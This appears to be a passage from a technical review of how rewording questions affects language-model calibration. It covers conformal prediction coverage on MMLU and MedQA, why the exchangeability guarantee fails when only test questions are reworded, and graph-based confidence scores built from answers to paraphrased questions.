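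When all questions are reworded, the prediction sets get larger. On MMLU, the sets from one wording grew from 2.17 to 2.58 options while coverage stayed at about 90%. The reworded questions were harder for the model, but coverage held because the threshold was also set on reworded questions. When only the test questions are reworded, the threshold doesn't reflect the added difficulty, and coverage can fall.

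The losses were larger on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. Rewording only the test questions lowered coverage from 90.5% to 85.0% for one wording. For the average over six wordings, coverage fell from 90.0% to 81.8%, so the correct answer was missing almost twice as often as promised. Coverage for the trained probe stayed at 90.8%. Some of the loss may come from bad rewordings. If a first attempt failed the automatic checks, the program requested a single line of at most 20 words, too short for much of a patient's history. The paper reports how similar the rewordings were to the originals for three benchmarks, but not for MedQA.

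On a reading-comprehension benchmark, the coverage of token probabilities from a single wording fell from 89.9% to 88.4% with Qwen3-14B. It also fell with the larger Qwen3-32B, from 88.9% to 86.1%.

The figures for the trained probe need some caution because they differ between tables. For MMLU with only the test questions reworded, the paper gives a coverage of 92.1% in one table, 87.1% in another and 85.5% in a third. The last deserves the most weight because it is an average over three runs. In those runs, average coverage over the five benchmarks was 89.0%, not 93.5%. On this evidence, the probe is less robust than the main results suggest, though its coverage is still closer to the target than that of averaged token probabilities.

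### Why the guarantee can fail

Rewording all the questions by the same random procedure keeps them exchangeable. If only the test question is reworded, it is no longer exchangeable with the calibration questions, so the rank argument does not apply. Coverage may still be 90%, but this is not guaranteed.

Xin and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds again under an extra condition. Their score for a question uses only paraphrases of it. These are paraphrases of the original for a calibration question, but paraphrases of a paraphrase for a reworded test question. The condition is that both kinds follow the same probability distribution, which makes the scores exchangeable again.

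A generator would meet this condition if it picked at random from one fixed list of wordings, whichever wording it received. A real generator stays close to its input, so a paraphrase of a paraphrase can drift. The generator in the experiment also discarded any paraphrase identical to its input. It could turn the original into "Which city is Australia's capital?" but could never return that wording when given it as input, and this alone means it did not strictly meet the condition.

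Xin and colleagues say they have not shown that the condition holds in their experiment, and their results suggest that it did not. The proof covers any score that depends only on the paraphrases, including token probabilities averaged over six of them. If the condition had held, coverage for that score would also have been about 90% instead of 86.9%. Its sets were also smaller than on the original questions, so the averaged probabilities were probably more concentrated on a few options when the input was already a paraphrase. Where the trained probe kept its coverage, it probably did so because it is less sensitive to wording, not because the theorem applied.

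A weaker version of the theorem allows for small violations. If the two distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score uses $m$ paraphrases, coverage changes by at most $m\varepsilon$. To guarantee a change of at most one percentage point with six paraphrases, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below about 0.0017, which is very strict for distributions over whole sentences.

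Rewording a question affects coverage only when it moves a correct option's score across the threshold. Xin and colleagues kept the threshold fixed and compared the distributions of the trained probe's scores for correct options before and after rewording. The distributions differed most on the dialogue benchmark, by 13.5 points at the score where the gap was largest, but coverage fell by only 2.7 points. On MMLU the gap was never more than 5.9 points, but coverage fell by 4.5 points because the distributions differed close to the threshold. The average spread over all questions would not have predicted which benchmark lost more coverage.

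Sets for individual questions changed even where coverage held. Xin and colleagues counted how many options entered or left the set when a question was reworded. The next table gives averages over three runs and five benchmarks, with only the test questions reworded:

| Score | Coverage | Set size | Options that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, one wording | 91.4% | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Token probability, average over six | 86.1% | 2.04 | 0.58 |
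| Probe trained on original questions, one wording | 89.6% | 1.37 | 0.20 |
| Probe trained on paraphrases too, one wording | 90.0% | 1.36 | 0.20 |
| The same probe, average over six | 89.8% | 1.33 | 0.17 |

Most of the improvement comes from the probe and very little from the paraphrases. The probe was trained on about 4,000 labelled questions from the same benchmark and picked the right option for 80% of reworded questions, compared with 66% for the model's own token probabilities. A more accurate score allows smaller sets. Averaging the probe's output over six wordings reduced the number of changed options by 16%. In a separate study, the reduction was 13% when the threshold was set on original questions and 5% when both the probe and the threshold were based on reworded ones.

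The simplest safeguard for a developer is to include reworded questions in the calibration set, preferably in real users' wording. Kim and Kang give similar advice for token probability, whose ECE changes with the prompt.

### Agreement across rewordings as a confidence score

If a model's answer changes when a question is reworded, the model may be uncertain. An experimenter can ask a question in several wordings, instead of repeating the same one, and use the share of answers that agree as the confidence. *Just Rephrase It!* and SPUQ are methods of this kind.

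The electricity bill question in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows why sampling answers from both wordings might help. Repeating only the original wording gives a sampled confidence of 0.80 in a wrong answer. The model was nearly always right on the paraphrase, so taking half the answers from it gives a confidence of 0.55 in the correct answer, which reflects the model's uncertainty.

For a fair test, both methods need the same number of answers, since more answers improve a sampled confidence by themselves. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Confidence Calibration for Large Language Models*, made such a comparison. Their method has four steps:

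1. A model answers a question 30 times.
2. Another model converts each answer into an embedding, and the similarity between every pair of embeddings is calculated.
3. The answers become the points of a graph, and the similarities become the weights of the lines between them.
4. A small neural network, trained on graphs with labelled answers, estimates the probability that each answer is correct. It receives the pattern of agreement but not the text.

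In the version with rewordings, GPT-4 first paraphrases the question, and the 30 answers are divided evenly among the paraphrases. Each cell in the table gives the result for one wording, then for several:

| Model and questions | Brier score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.136 → 0.141 | 0.864 → 0.853 | 0.035 → 0.036 |
| Llama3-8B, CoQA | 0.124 → 0.118 | 0.768 → 0.776 | 0.013 → 0.015 |
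| Llama3-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.151 → 0.173 | 0.732 → 0.736 | 0.037 → 0.039 |
| Llama3-8B, HotpotQA | 0.142 → 0.142 | 0.815 → 0.821 | 0.023 → 0.021 |
| Vicuna-7B, TriviaQA | 0.169 → 0.165 | 0.816 → 0.815 | 0.028 → 0.025 |
| Vicuna-7B, CoQA | 0.184 → 0.168 | 0.754 → 0.763 | 0.032 → 0.030 |
| Vicuna-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.202 → 0.202 | 0.774 → 0.764 | 0.059 → 0.063 |
| Vicuna-7B, HotpotQA | 0.132 → 0.131 | 0.791 → 0.790 | 0.022 → 0.025 |

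Li and colleagues expected rewordings to improve calibration by making a model's uncertainty more visible, but their results show no general gain. Averaged over the eight rows, the Brier score is 0.155 with either one wording or several. The AUROC is 0.789 with one wording and 0.790 with several, and the ECE is 0.031 and 0.032.

The trained network may have hidden part of the benefit of rewording. If answers to a single wording agree too much, the network learns to discount that agreement, so the single-wording and reworded versions both end up well calibrated. A confidence score that is just the share of matching answers has no such correction and might improve more with rewording. Rewording could still have helped rank right answers above wrong ones, but the AUROC shows no sign of this. Both models are also small and old by current standards.

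Training clearly improved calibration. On TriviaQA with Llama3-8B, the trained network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.035, compared with 0.076 for an earlier method that calculates confidence directly from the graph, or 0.049 after that method was recalibrated. A network trained on TriviaQA had an ECE of 0.077 on CoQA and 0.16 on TruthfulQA, so changing the dataset hurt calibration far more than changing the wording did.

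The conformal experiment also compares one wording with several, by averaging token probabilities over six paraphrases. Repeating a single wording would give the same probabilities, apart from rounding differences. Averaging over the paraphrases made the prediction sets slightly larger in the original setting (2.39 options instead of 2.27) and worsened coverage when only the test questions were reworded. Xin and colleagues adapted the averaged score from SPUQ, but SPUQ gives one uncertainty value per question instead of a score for each option, so the result doesn't show how well SPUQ itself works.

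Rewording requires extra computation in both cases. The graph method needs 30 answers per question even without rewording, which adds calls to GPT-4. In the conformal experiment, scoring one MMLU question took 20 milliseconds with the original wording and 1,627 with six paraphrases, or 83 times as long. In batches of 16 questions, it took 23 to 37 times as long. Nearly all the time for single questions was spent writing the paraphrases, and using two instead of six saved less than 3%. If the paraphrases and the model's activations for them are already stored, the remaining steps take at most 0.2 milliseconds, but this works only for questions known in advance.
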